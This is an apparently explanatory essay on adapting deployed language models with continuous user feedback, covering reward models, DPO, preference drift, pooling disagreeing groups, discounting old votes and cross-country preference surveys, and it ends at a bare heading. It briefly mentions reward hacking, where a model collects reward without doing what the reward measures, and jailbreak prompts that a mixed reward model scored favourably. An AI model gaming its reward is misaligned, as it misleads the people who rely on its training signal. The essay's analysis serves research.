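# Adapting deployed language models with continuous feedback from different regions, industries and cultures

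## Background: how a deployed model learns from feedback

Developers can keep updating a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after its release. They can collect reactions from its users across countries and industries and train the next version on them. OpenAI did an early form of this with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company trained the model on prompts that people had typed into earlier versions and on separate labellers' comparisons of the answers. Continuous feedback from deployment lets users judge the answers as well as supply the prompts.

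A new model starts out as a base model, a network trained mostly on web text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It does little else but continue text. For example, it may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers then turn the base model into a usable assistant through post-training. They train it to imitate example answers and to solve mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. They also train it on people's preferences, which cover qualities a computer can't check, such as tact. User feedback enters mostly at this stage.

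### Preference pairs and the reward model

Suppose someone new to an office asks a model how to address a senior colleague in an email. Answer A recommends title and surname, and answer B recommends the first name. A reader who sees both and picks A has produced a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label for the one she preferred. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert observes, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The label shows only that she preferred A to B, so A may still be poor advice.

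Nobody can collect a label for every answer that a model might write, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the labels. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects rewards to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

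The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. If A scores 1 more than B, the probability that a reader picks A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and no difference gives 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by lowering the average of −log P over all the pairs. When A is ahead by 1, a choice of A adds 0.31 to the total and a choice of B adds 1.31, so the unexpected choice changes the model more.

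The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as rewards of −3 and −4, so a reward model trained on pairs has no zero point below which an answer is bad. The formula also does not distinguish one reader's uncertainty from disagreement among readers. If A is chosen over B 73% of the time, the fitted difference is about 1, whether one reader wavers between the two or, out of a hundred readers, 73 always choose A and 27 always choose B.

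### Training the policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective, which in words is:

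maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, training for a higher score would move the policy away from such answers, and the policy might also collapse into producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

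The solution to this problem is to multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. If a starting model recommends title and surname half the time and first names the other half, and the reward for title and surname is higher by 1, the ideal trained policy recommends title and surname 73% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.25. If the reward difference came from a hundred readers with fixed views, 73 of whom wanted title and surname, the model with the lower β would give the answer the other 27 wanted only 2% of the time. How much of a minority's preference remains in the model therefore depends partly on β, which users never see.

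Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to that objective to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of its trained probability over its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the developer can put the difference in rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the pairs. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the policy has the order wrong. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat a standard form of RLHF at summarising and at single-turn dialogue. The reward in DPO is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, and it can become outdated as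 people's judgements change, just as a separate reward model can.

### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when the developer releases a version of the model and people ask it questions. Users give explicit feedback when they judge an answer on purpose, by clicking a thumbs-up, choosing between two answers side by side or writing a complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as rephrasing a question or pasting the suggested greeting into an email. Lambert lists time on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question among such signals, and cautions that developers may adopt them without examining how they interact with the setting. A user may close a tab because she got what she needed or because she gave up.

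The developer then removes spam, private details and complaints unrelated to the answer, such as those about a slow connection, from the collected feedback. To turn the rest into training data, annotators may compare two new answers to a real user's question, or the developer may use the users' own choices as labels. Some algorithms can also learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without a paired comparison. The developer uses the labelled data to retrain the reward model and then the policy (DPO combines these steps). The developer evaluates the new version on fixed test questions and with human judges, and may also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the outcomes. If the new version passes, the developer releases it and collects users' reactions to its answers for the next round.

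Repeated collection matters because each retraining changes the model's answers. Feedback on the current version's answers, called on-policy data, shows the mistakes the model makes now, while off-policy data shows the mistakes of earlier versions. Lambert considers on-policy collection important for effective training, though he concedes that the need for it "is not well documented". Developers repeated this cycle with paid annotators long before they relied on users. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly batches, costing about half a million dollars for a smaller order, with the hope that the model visibly improves by week four or five. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, used feedback collected in 14 stages. After deployment, users judge the answers, and collection has no fixed end.

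More rounds of feedback do not guarantee a better model. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a review of 95 papers, point out that in reinforcement learning the order in which feedback arrives can change the result. Two developers who use the same labels in a different order may end up with different models, and neither can easily tell whether a much better one was possible.

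A developer can also respond to feedback without retraining the model. If users in one country find its advice on greetings too informal, it may be enough to change a regional setting in the product or add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The developer can undo either change at once, and neither alters the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kirk and colleagues cite work in which a 4,600-word prompt was an effective alternative to further training where data were scarce. Retraining can affect behaviour that nobody thought to write an instruction for, but it can also change behaviour that nobody meant to alter. An improvement that follows a new instruction is therefore not evidence that retraining works, even if user feedback prompted both the instruction and the retraining.

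### Who supplies the feedback

Paid annotators follow written guidelines and can take time over an answer, but there are few of them. In most of the papers that Kirk and colleagues reviewed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and in one prominent dataset 20 people contributed 80% of the feedback. The annotators were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Several papers reported low agreement between annotators even with detailed guidelines. Only nine of the 50 papers on recent language models documented their workforce well. The review stopped collecting papers in February 2023, so its numbers describe the field's early practice.

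Researchers who want a broader sample can recruit a panel selected by country, age or other traits. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) summarises one such panel, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated more than 8,000 conversations with 21 models. The panel covered many countries but averaged only 20 people in each. Surveying a panel only once also leaves out any later changes in its members' opinions.

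Public voting sites such as Arena let any visitor put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. New votes arrive continuously, and each costs little. But the votes come only from people who know of the site and choose to visit it, and visitors who are testing models for fun may not need the advice they rate.

A product may have millions of users, each with a real need behind their questions. Frik and colleagues, who did their study with the online marketplace eBay, found gaps in how companies collect feedback from these users. Of 40 products with generative AI features, 8 offered no way to give feedback. The others almost always asked for negative feedback and much less often for positive. When the researchers tested a feedback tool with 13 American eBay users, the participants disagreed about whether a thumb rates the answer just given or the whole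 feature. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to show that a count of thumbs can mix ratings of the two.

The form of feedback limits its use as much as its source does. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) surveys the main forms. Numerical scores are simple to train on, but people find it hard to reduce a complicated answer to one number, and the scores depend heavily on personal taste. Rankings tend to be easier to collect. Unlike scores and rankings, written comments and edits record what was wrong with an answer, but developers have to do more work to turn them into a training signal. The survey also acknowledges that a single function from answers to feedback may fail to capture the views of people who contradict one another.

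### Five ways for a reward model to go stale

A stale reward model predicts current judgements worse than it predicted the judgements it was trained on. Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift", but such drift is only one of five causes of staleness. The question about the senior colleague can illustrate all five.

| Change | What has moved | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | The same people come to prefer a different answer to the same prompt | The office grows less formal, and staff who preferred title and surname now prefer the first name |
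| Standard drift | People change how good an answer must be to count as acceptable, whether or not their ranking changes | Staff still prefer title and surname, but now reject any answer without a sample opening line |
| Population shift | Different people use the model or give feedback | The firm opens a branch where first names are usual, and the new staff start to rate answers |
| Task shift | Users ask for different things | Staff stop asking about emails and ask how to address the colleague in a group chat |
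| Policy shift | The model's answers move away from those on which the reward model was trained | A retrained model replies with a page on etiquette, a kind of answer that the reward model has never scored |

Preference pairs cannot reveal a pure case of standard drift. If readers become equally stricter about both answers, the difference between the two scores stays the same, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only that difference. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers would register the change, as would a vote for "neither is good", but Kirk and colleagues found that most collection schemes omit that option. Task shift raises a separate question, which the review leaves open, of how far a model can generalise from the feedback it has, especially to questions unlike any in the training data. Policy shift, unlike the others, is caused by the developer. The KL penalty limits how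 far the model moves in each retraining, but if each round starts from the previous version and measures the penalty against it, small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

A fall in approval does not show its cause. Suppose 80% of the ratings on greeting advice were favourable in spring and 70% in autumn. If a new branch supplies a quarter of the autumn ratings and approves of 40% of answers, while everyone else still approves of 80%, the overall rate falls to 70% without anyone changing their mind. Stricter standards among the existing staff could produce the same figure, and so could a model that has become long-winded. Recorded approval can also fall with no change in users' judgement or in the answers. Some of the products that Frik and colleagues inspected asked for both praise and complaints on the web but only for complaints on a phone, so recorded approval would fall if users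 moved from the web to their phones.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Discounting old labels helps under preference drift, because they no longer reflect what people prefer, but under population shift they remain right for the people who gave them, and discounting them would make the model worse for the original office. To identify the cause, the developer has to hold other factors constant. Asking the same people to judge the same stored pair of answers again tests whether their ranking has changed, and asking them to rate each answer on its own tests whether their standard has. Separate figures for old and new users show whether the population has changed, and sorting the ratings by type of question shows whether the tasks have. Fresh labels on the current model's answers show whether the reward model still scores them correctly.

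### Three claims

Much of this would be unnecessary if human preferences and values were stable, universal and objective. Kirk and colleagues concluded that early work on feedback often relied on these simplifying assumptions, which they found unsatisfactory. If the assumptions held, a small pool of careful annotators could speak for everyone, and developers would need new labels only for new tasks and new kinds of answer. The case for continuous feedback from varied users rejects these assumptions and rests on three other claims.

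One claim made for user feedback is that a widely deployed model collects it from people whom a fixed pool of paid annotators misses. Frik and colleagues cautiously call user feedback "potentially more representative". A model may have users in every country and still learn mainly from the few who press a feedback button, so whether the claim holds depends on who responds.

Repeatedly collecting feedback can track changes in what people want only if the developer can tell a change in preferences from a change in users, standards, tasks or answers. A steady stream of ratings is not enough, as the example of the two offices shows.

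The third claim is that training on the result makes the model better. Testing this requires a comparison with a model that did not receive the training. It also requires a measure of quality other than the reward that the training raised, because a model can learn to collect reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This claim could be false even if the other two are true. A developer might hear from both offices and follow every change in their manners, but then train a single model on the pooled votes and find that it gives the smaller office the wrong advice.

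## Theory: pooling groups that disagree and discounting old preferences

A developer who trains a single model on votes from two offices combines their views by some rule, even if nobody chose it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives that rule for a standard reward model. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. A voter's country and the month in which she voted are both hidden context if the training data omit them.

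### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to such votes ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of voters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. No real dataset meets these conditions exactly, but they are favourable, so a developer can't expect to avoid the result by collecting more votes.

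With only two answers, Borda count is a majority vote, which ignores how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But 80% of the votes go against mentioning it, and the learned reward for doing so is 1.39 lower than the reward for leaving it out, which is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2.

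Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, though it can be recovered in some cases, such as when hidden differences act like the same random noise on every answer. They don't consider the low weight on intense preferences always a fault, since a model that catered to the most extreme users could be dangerous.

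With three answers, a reward model can reject the one that most users rank first. Suppose 60 users in a hundred rank the answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each rival with 60% of the vote. Y gets 40% against X but 100% against Z, so it averages 70% and the reward model puts it first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the rejection of an option that wins every head-to-head contest among the known failures that reward models inherit from Borda count.

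In this case the failure is arguably a good compromise, because the minority gets its first choice and the majority its second. But Y wins only because the developer collected comparisons with Z, which nobody ranks first. Without those comparisons, X would win. The 60 users in the majority could also make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y. Y's average would then fall to 40% and Z's would rise to 50%, so X would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose votes train a model may therefore have a reason to misreport what they want.

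### Two regions and one reward

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show that, for a single pair of answers, the best-fitting reward model predicts the average of the groups' preference rates, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose region A supplies 80% of the feedback and prefers answer X to answer Y in 60% of cases, while region B supplies 20% and prefers X in 10%. The pooled rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, so the reward model gives both answers the same reward, although region B strongly prefers Y.

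In the table, the weights change and the opinions stay the same. The last column assumes that the starting model gives each answer half the time and that β, the strength of the KL penalty in training, is 0.25.

| Weight on A and B | Pooled rate for X | Reward of X minus reward of Y | How often the trained policy gives X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 55% | 0.20 | 69% |
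| 50% and 50% | 35% | −0.62 | 8% |

If region A's share of the feedback grows from 80% to 90%, perhaps because the product became popular there, the policy goes from giving X half the time to giving it 69% of the time. A developer who looked only at the pooled votes would see a trend towards X, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect using GPT-4 to simulate annotators. They trained single reward models on two groups with different tastes and varied the ratio between the groups. With equal numbers, the reward model correctly predicted 70% of the smaller group's choices on test pairs. At two to one it predicted 49%, and at ten to one 42%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy for the larger group rose only from 67% to 72%. Most of the smaller group's loss in accuracy came between equal numbers and two to one, so a pooled model can fail even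 a fairly large minority.

### Remedies and what they assume

A developer first has to find out whether hidden disagreement matters in its data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one, with a wide range where voters seem to apply different criteria. They tested this on a public dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes and 77% for the harmlessness votes, but 53% for the two together. The lower share for the combined votes revealed the mixture, even though the model was given no information about it.

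They then scored answers by the bottom of the range, to penalise contested ones. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. The cautious scoring cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This method suits conflicts between helpfulness and safety, but it would be a poor way to settle a dispute about greetings, because every answer is contested and none is dangerous.

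Reweighting is the simplest remedy if the developer knows where each vote came from. It multiplies each vote by the region's intended share divided by its actual share. To give the two regions equal weight, each of region A's votes counts as 0.625 and each of region B's as 2.5. This reduces precision, since 1,000 votes weighted this way are only as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also assumes that the people who vote in each region resemble those who don't. If only region B's angriest users vote, each of their votes still counts as 2.5. Reweighting also still produces one reward for everyone. Under equal weights, the policy nearly always gives Y, which 60% of region A's votes oppose.

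When votes aren't labelled by region, the developer can try to infer the groups from the votes themselves. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its own users, and repeat. In a test with 60 simulated users in two equal groups, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. The method needs several votes from each user, and the developer must choose the number of groups beforehand. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a set of reward models specified in advance works poorly when preferences change, and proposes a model that adapts to new preferences from examples.

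Even with a separate reward model for each group, it is still unclear what a single policy should do. Chakraborty and colleagues use a max-min objective, which maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off. At each step, their algorithm finds that group and trains the policy on its reward. In one test, the max-min policy's answers beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A policy trained on a pooled reward from a ten-to-one mixture of the two groups' preferences won 55% and 45% of the time. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 judged the answers.

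The max-min objective has a deeper problem. The developer needs a common baseline to say which group is worst off, and comparisons don't supply one because Bradley-Terry rewards have no zero point. Separate reward models would put X ahead of Y by 0.41 in region A and behind it by 2.20 in region B. If the developer sets the reward of X to zero in both regions, Y is worth −0.41 to region A and 2.20 to region B. Region A is then worse off than region B whenever the policy gives Y, so the max-min policy (ignoring the KL penalty) always gives X. If the developer sets the reward of Y to zero instead, the same votes produce a policy that always gives Y. Max-min also gives a worst-off group of ten people as much power as it would give a worst-off group of ten million.

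Personalisation avoids choosing one answer for everyone by giving region A's users X and region B's users Y. It assumes that the developer knows enough about each user when she asks, and that the answer affects only her. A user's region is only a rough guide to her preference, since 40% of region A's votes are for Y. The second assumption fails when, for example, two offices must agree on one greeting for a joint letter.

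*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates how strongly people feel from how long they take to choose, on the theory that a quick choice reveals a strong preference. Combining choices with response times can give an estimate of the average preference that choices alone cannot. The method assumes that all voters require the same amount of evidence before they decide. In a live product, response times would also include delays from slow reading and interruptions.

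### Why the weights are a value judgement

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how badly a trained policy can serve its users on average. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the policy delivers, in the worst case. The bounds depend on a sharpness parameter, which describes how consistently people choose the option that benefits them more. Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half of its head-to-head comparisons against any other policy, has a worst-case distortion of about half this parameter, and no method can guarantee less. For RLHF and DPO, worst-case distortion is at least about the full parameter even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with the parameter or be unbounded, depending on which pairs people compare.

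These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists in its bibliography a reply to Gölz and colleagues entitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", so the pessimistic reading is disputed. Both sides judge a model by its average benefit to users. That standard is a value judgment, and someone who cares most about the worst-off group would reject it.

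Counting every vote once gives a user who votes a hundred times a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once, and gives a region where the product is new hardly any. The developer could instead give equal weight to each user, each resident or each region, or more weight to those whom a bad answer would hurt most. If regions get equal weight, the result depends on where the borders lie. Splitting region A into two regions with identical opinions would raise X's pooled rate from 35% to 43%. More feedback would make the estimate of each region's opinion more precise, but it would not show which weighting is right. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every way of training on preferences is a rule for collective decisions, so a developer who keeps the default of counting every vote once is also choosing a rule.

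### Discounting old votes

Time raises a similar question of weights, between people's past votes and their recent ones. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model assumes that an answer has the same reward whenever people judge it. The dynamic version lets the reward depend on the time t:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A at t − reward of B at t))

A developer could fit this model by training a new reward model for every month, but each would have only one month's votes to learn from. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, take another route. They fit only the reward at the present time, T, and use old votes as imperfect evidence about it. Each vote's contribution to the training loss shrinks with its age:

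loss = sum over votes of γ^(T − t − 1) × (−log P(recorded choice at time T))

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. A vote from the latest period has a weight of 1, one from the period before has γ, one from the period before that has γ², and so on. As γ approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary loss.

The last step turns the discounted reward model into a method for training the policy directly, called non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). Son and colleagues replace the rewards in the discounted loss with DPO's expression for them, which depends on the policy's probabilities. Each vote shifts the policy in the same direction as in DPO, but old votes shift it less. The method requires a date on every vote but adds almost no computation.

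At a discount of 0.9 a month, a year-old vote counts 0.9^12, or 0.28, times as much as a new one, and a two-year-old vote counts 0.08 times as much. If 100 people a month vote on X against Y and the developer has years of records, the discounted votes are as informative as 1,900 equally weighted votes. The estimate of support for X then has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points when opinion is near 50%. At a discount of 0.5, the votes are only as informative as 300 equally weighted votes, and the standard error is 2.9 points.

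The faster discount gives a noisier estimate but uses fresher data. The average vote, by weight, is nine months older than the newest at 0.9 and one month older at 0.5. If support for X rises by 1 point a month, the estimate lags by 9 points at 0.9 and by 1 point at 0.5, so the faster discount is much better. If support rises by only a tenth of a point a month, the lags are 0.9 and 0.1 points, and the slower discount is better because it is much less noisy. Fast discounting is riskiest for small groups. A region that supplies 20 of the 100 monthly votes would have a standard error of about 6.5 points at 0.5.

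### What the guarantee covers

Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the reward that the trained policy loses relative to the best policy for current preferences. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with the discount at its recommended value, the bound is:

regret ≤ d × √B × n^(−1/4), where γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

Here n is the number of votes, d the number of parameters, T the number of time steps, and B an upper limit on how far the true parameters move in total. The discount factor falls as B rises, giving old votes less weight because faster change makes them less useful. For fixed B, halving the bound takes 16 times as many votes, compared with four times as many for standard methods when preferences are stable.

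The proof covers simple policies in which each answer's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and both weights and features must stay within limits. The starting model must produce a wide enough variety of answers, and every time step must supply a minimum number of votes. The developer must also know B, which means knowing how much people will have changed before measuring it. If preferences drift at a steady rate forever, B grows in proportion to time, and the bound grows with it instead of shrinking. The guarantee improves with more data only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of votes.

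### Experiments with constructed drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on an artificial problem with eight parameters and 100 time steps. Preferences were stable for the first third of the period, changed gradually during the second and were stable again in the last. NS-DPO predicted more than 80% of current preferences correctly at any discount between 0.5 and 0.97, and ordinary DPO did worse. A sliding window, which drops old votes entirely, eventually matched NS-DPO when the window covered just the final stable stretch. It is reassuring that the discount needn't be exact, because choosing it according to the theory requires a quantity nobody knows.

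They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three datasets with artificial drift. One used survey answers from different countries, with labels that first reflected American opinion and gradually shifted to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, on questions where the two countries clearly differed. NS-DPO correctly predicted more than 60% of the final country's preferences, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt hardly helped ordinary DPO.

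In the second dataset, one automatic reward model labelled the earlier pairs and another labelled the later ones, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100. NS-DPO and DPO performed alike when the two labellers disagreed on up to 70% of the training pairs. NS-DPO led by up to 20 percentage points when they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the switch came late, because DPO had then learned mostly from the old labeller. The two methods also performed alike when there was no switch. In the third dataset, the preferences shifted from helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO led by more than 10 points when the shift was gradual.

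No person changed her mind in any of these tests. For sudden changes in the third dataset, Son and colleagues also used the known time of the change to set the discount, at about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. A developer working with a deployed model would not know when the change happened. The tests measured whether the policy's implied rewards ranked pairs correctly, and a policy can rank answers well without writing better ones. The experiments support only the conclusion that discounting helps when the change is large, recent and of the kind the method assumes.

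### Three hard cases

An estimate with a fixed discount lags behind a sudden change. Suppose a new law makes answer X bad advice, and support for it falls overnight from 80% to 20%. With a discount of 0.9 a month and a steady flow of votes, the estimate stays above 50% for nearly seven months. A discount of 0.5 would bring it down to 50% in one month, but it would also have made the estimates noisy in all the years when support was stable. A developer who knows about the law should discard the affected votes at once and leave the others unchanged.

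Long-run guarantees can hide this. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) studies systems that choose an option each round and learn from the response. If the amount of change is fixed, its bound on total regret grows as the number of rounds to the power 3/4 under gradual drift, and to the power 2/3 when sudden changes separate stable periods. The guarantee over many rounds is therefore better for sudden change, but a bound on total regret doesn't show how users fare in the first month after the law.

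Seasonal change poses a different problem, because the most relevant old votes may not be the most recent. If a vote's weight is multiplied by 0.9 each month, then in December a vote from June counts 0.53 and one from the previous December 0.28. If users want formal greetings at the end of the year and casual ones in summer, the discount gives more weight to the less relevant votes. *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation* (2026) reports that discounted regression handled periodic drift about as well as gradual drift. But the data were synthetic, and the rival methods ignored both the drift and the structure of the preferences, so the test doesn't isolate the value of discounting. A better remedy for a known cycle is to give the reward model the calendar month, so that it is no longer hidden context. The failure of Son and colleagues' time-stamped prompts doesn't count against this, because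 their model had to predict for step 101, a number absent from its training data, whereas December recurs every year.

Population shift is the most troublesome case because discounting can make it worse. Suppose 60% of region A's votes and 10% of region B's favour X. When region A's share of the votes rises from 80% to 90%, the older votes give a pooled rate of 50% for X and the newer ones 55%. NS-DPO gives the newer votes more weight, so it moves towards X faster than DPO would, and region B loses influence although its opinions haven't changed. Estimating each region separately and combining the estimates with fixed weights keeps the pooled rate constant.

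The test with the survey answers has this ambiguity. A dataset that blends 70% American opinion with 30% German opinion could describe Americans who are coming to think like Germans, or a product whose users are increasingly German. Son and colleagues mention demographic change as one possible cause of the drift they simulate. Discounting the American preferences is appropriate if the Americans have left, but if they still use the product, the method trains the model to disregard the preferences of current users.

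### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting also assumes that every opinion ages at the same rate, but some evidence from real behaviour suggests otherwise. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) examined 1,554 histories of how users engaged with a topic over time. In 77% of them the user kept returning to the topic, and in 13% interest faded. Short bursts of engagement could reflect either a passing need or the start of a lasting interest. Interest in a topic differs from a preference between answers, but if preferences behave similarly, a uniform discount discards a lot of good evidence to remove a little that is stale.

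*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a system that forgets selectively. A small network predicts how much a user will like each of several answers and tracks its confidence about each feature of users and answers. After an unusually large error, it lowers its confidence about the features involved and tries alternatives for them. If a user who liked short answers begins to want long ones, the system can relearn how long she likes answers to be and keep what it has learned about how formal she likes them.

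They tested it on PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, with simulated changes in preference. It beat discounting and sliding windows by 3 to 10 points, and it beat a version that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating by 4 points. A predictor that stopped learning after the change did worse than choosing at random. The system chooses among finished answers and does not change the language models, so the result shows that selective forgetting works for choosing answers but provides little evidence about retraining.

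Any such system has to keep offering some answers it currently rates as worse, or it will never detect that tastes have changed. *PREFER* (2026), a study of personalised summaries of product reviews, tested two versions of a system on an artificial shift in what the user cared about. Both followed the shift after a delay. The version that chose its material partly at random recovered better, while the other tended to stick to its early choices.

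It is harder to tell a change of mind from a slip. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) collected repeated judgements from real people, which the simulations lack. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the questions twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to the same question changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often on difficult questions. Models fitted to different sessions also agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

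Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Others showed no clear trend. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent votes when a change is genuine, and using methods that tolerate random errors when it is noise. It was often impossible to tell the two apart from choices alone, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. Their study covered days, and opinions may change more over years.

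Their result is relevant to PEARL, whose error tracker responds to a shift after a single interaction. That speed is useful if the user has changed her mind but wasteful if she misclicked, and the system reduced its confidence after about 40% of interactions. Even with a perfect detector, the developer would have to decide how far new preferences should override old ones. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual training, describes this as arbitration between values. Newer feedback usually deserves priority, but not if it came from a tired user or from one whose tastes the model itself had changed.

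## Preference surveys and panels across countries

Rules for pooling groups and discounting old votes matter only if people disagree about answers or change their minds. Most tests of those rules used simulated people, but since 2023, researchers and developers have asked thousands of real people in dozens of countries what they want from language models. The results show wide disagreement, much of it between people in the same country, but provide little evidence on whether anyone's preferences have changed.

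### Ratings linked to the people who gave them

The earlier PRISM dataset supplied the ratings for the PEARL test. To build it, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 English speakers in November and December 2023 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 other national studies to spread the remaining participants across world regions.

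Participants first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model. Most then held six conversations on subjects of their choice: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model.

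The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while a Llama model of similar size ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of these regional shifts may be due to chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen participants were so noisy that the top ten models were nearly tied. The topic of conversation also affected rankings. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversies and poorly in unguided ones, so two regions with identical tastes could rank it differently if their participants raised different subjects.

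People who asked the same thing provide better evidence of disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found that people in such groups still preferred different answers. One group consisted of seven religious and seven irreligious participants who opened by asking whether God exists. No model satisfied a majority. If Americans saw the most popular model beside three others chosen at random, they would pick it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

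The researchers also simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly, and all-male panels tended to choose worse models for everyone else. A panel of 100 white Americans chose slightly better for the whole population than a representative panel did, but worse for non-white Americans. This supports the claim that a narrow pool of raters leaves out some people's preferences, though the panels only chose among finished models and no one retrained a model on their ratings.

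PRISM also lets researchers compare what people say they want with what they choose. The survey asked participants how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were in general, and after each conversation they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice. The two ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the reason, a developer who trains on stated principles may end up with a different model from one who trains on choices between answers, even if the same people supply both.

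### When all the answers share the same values

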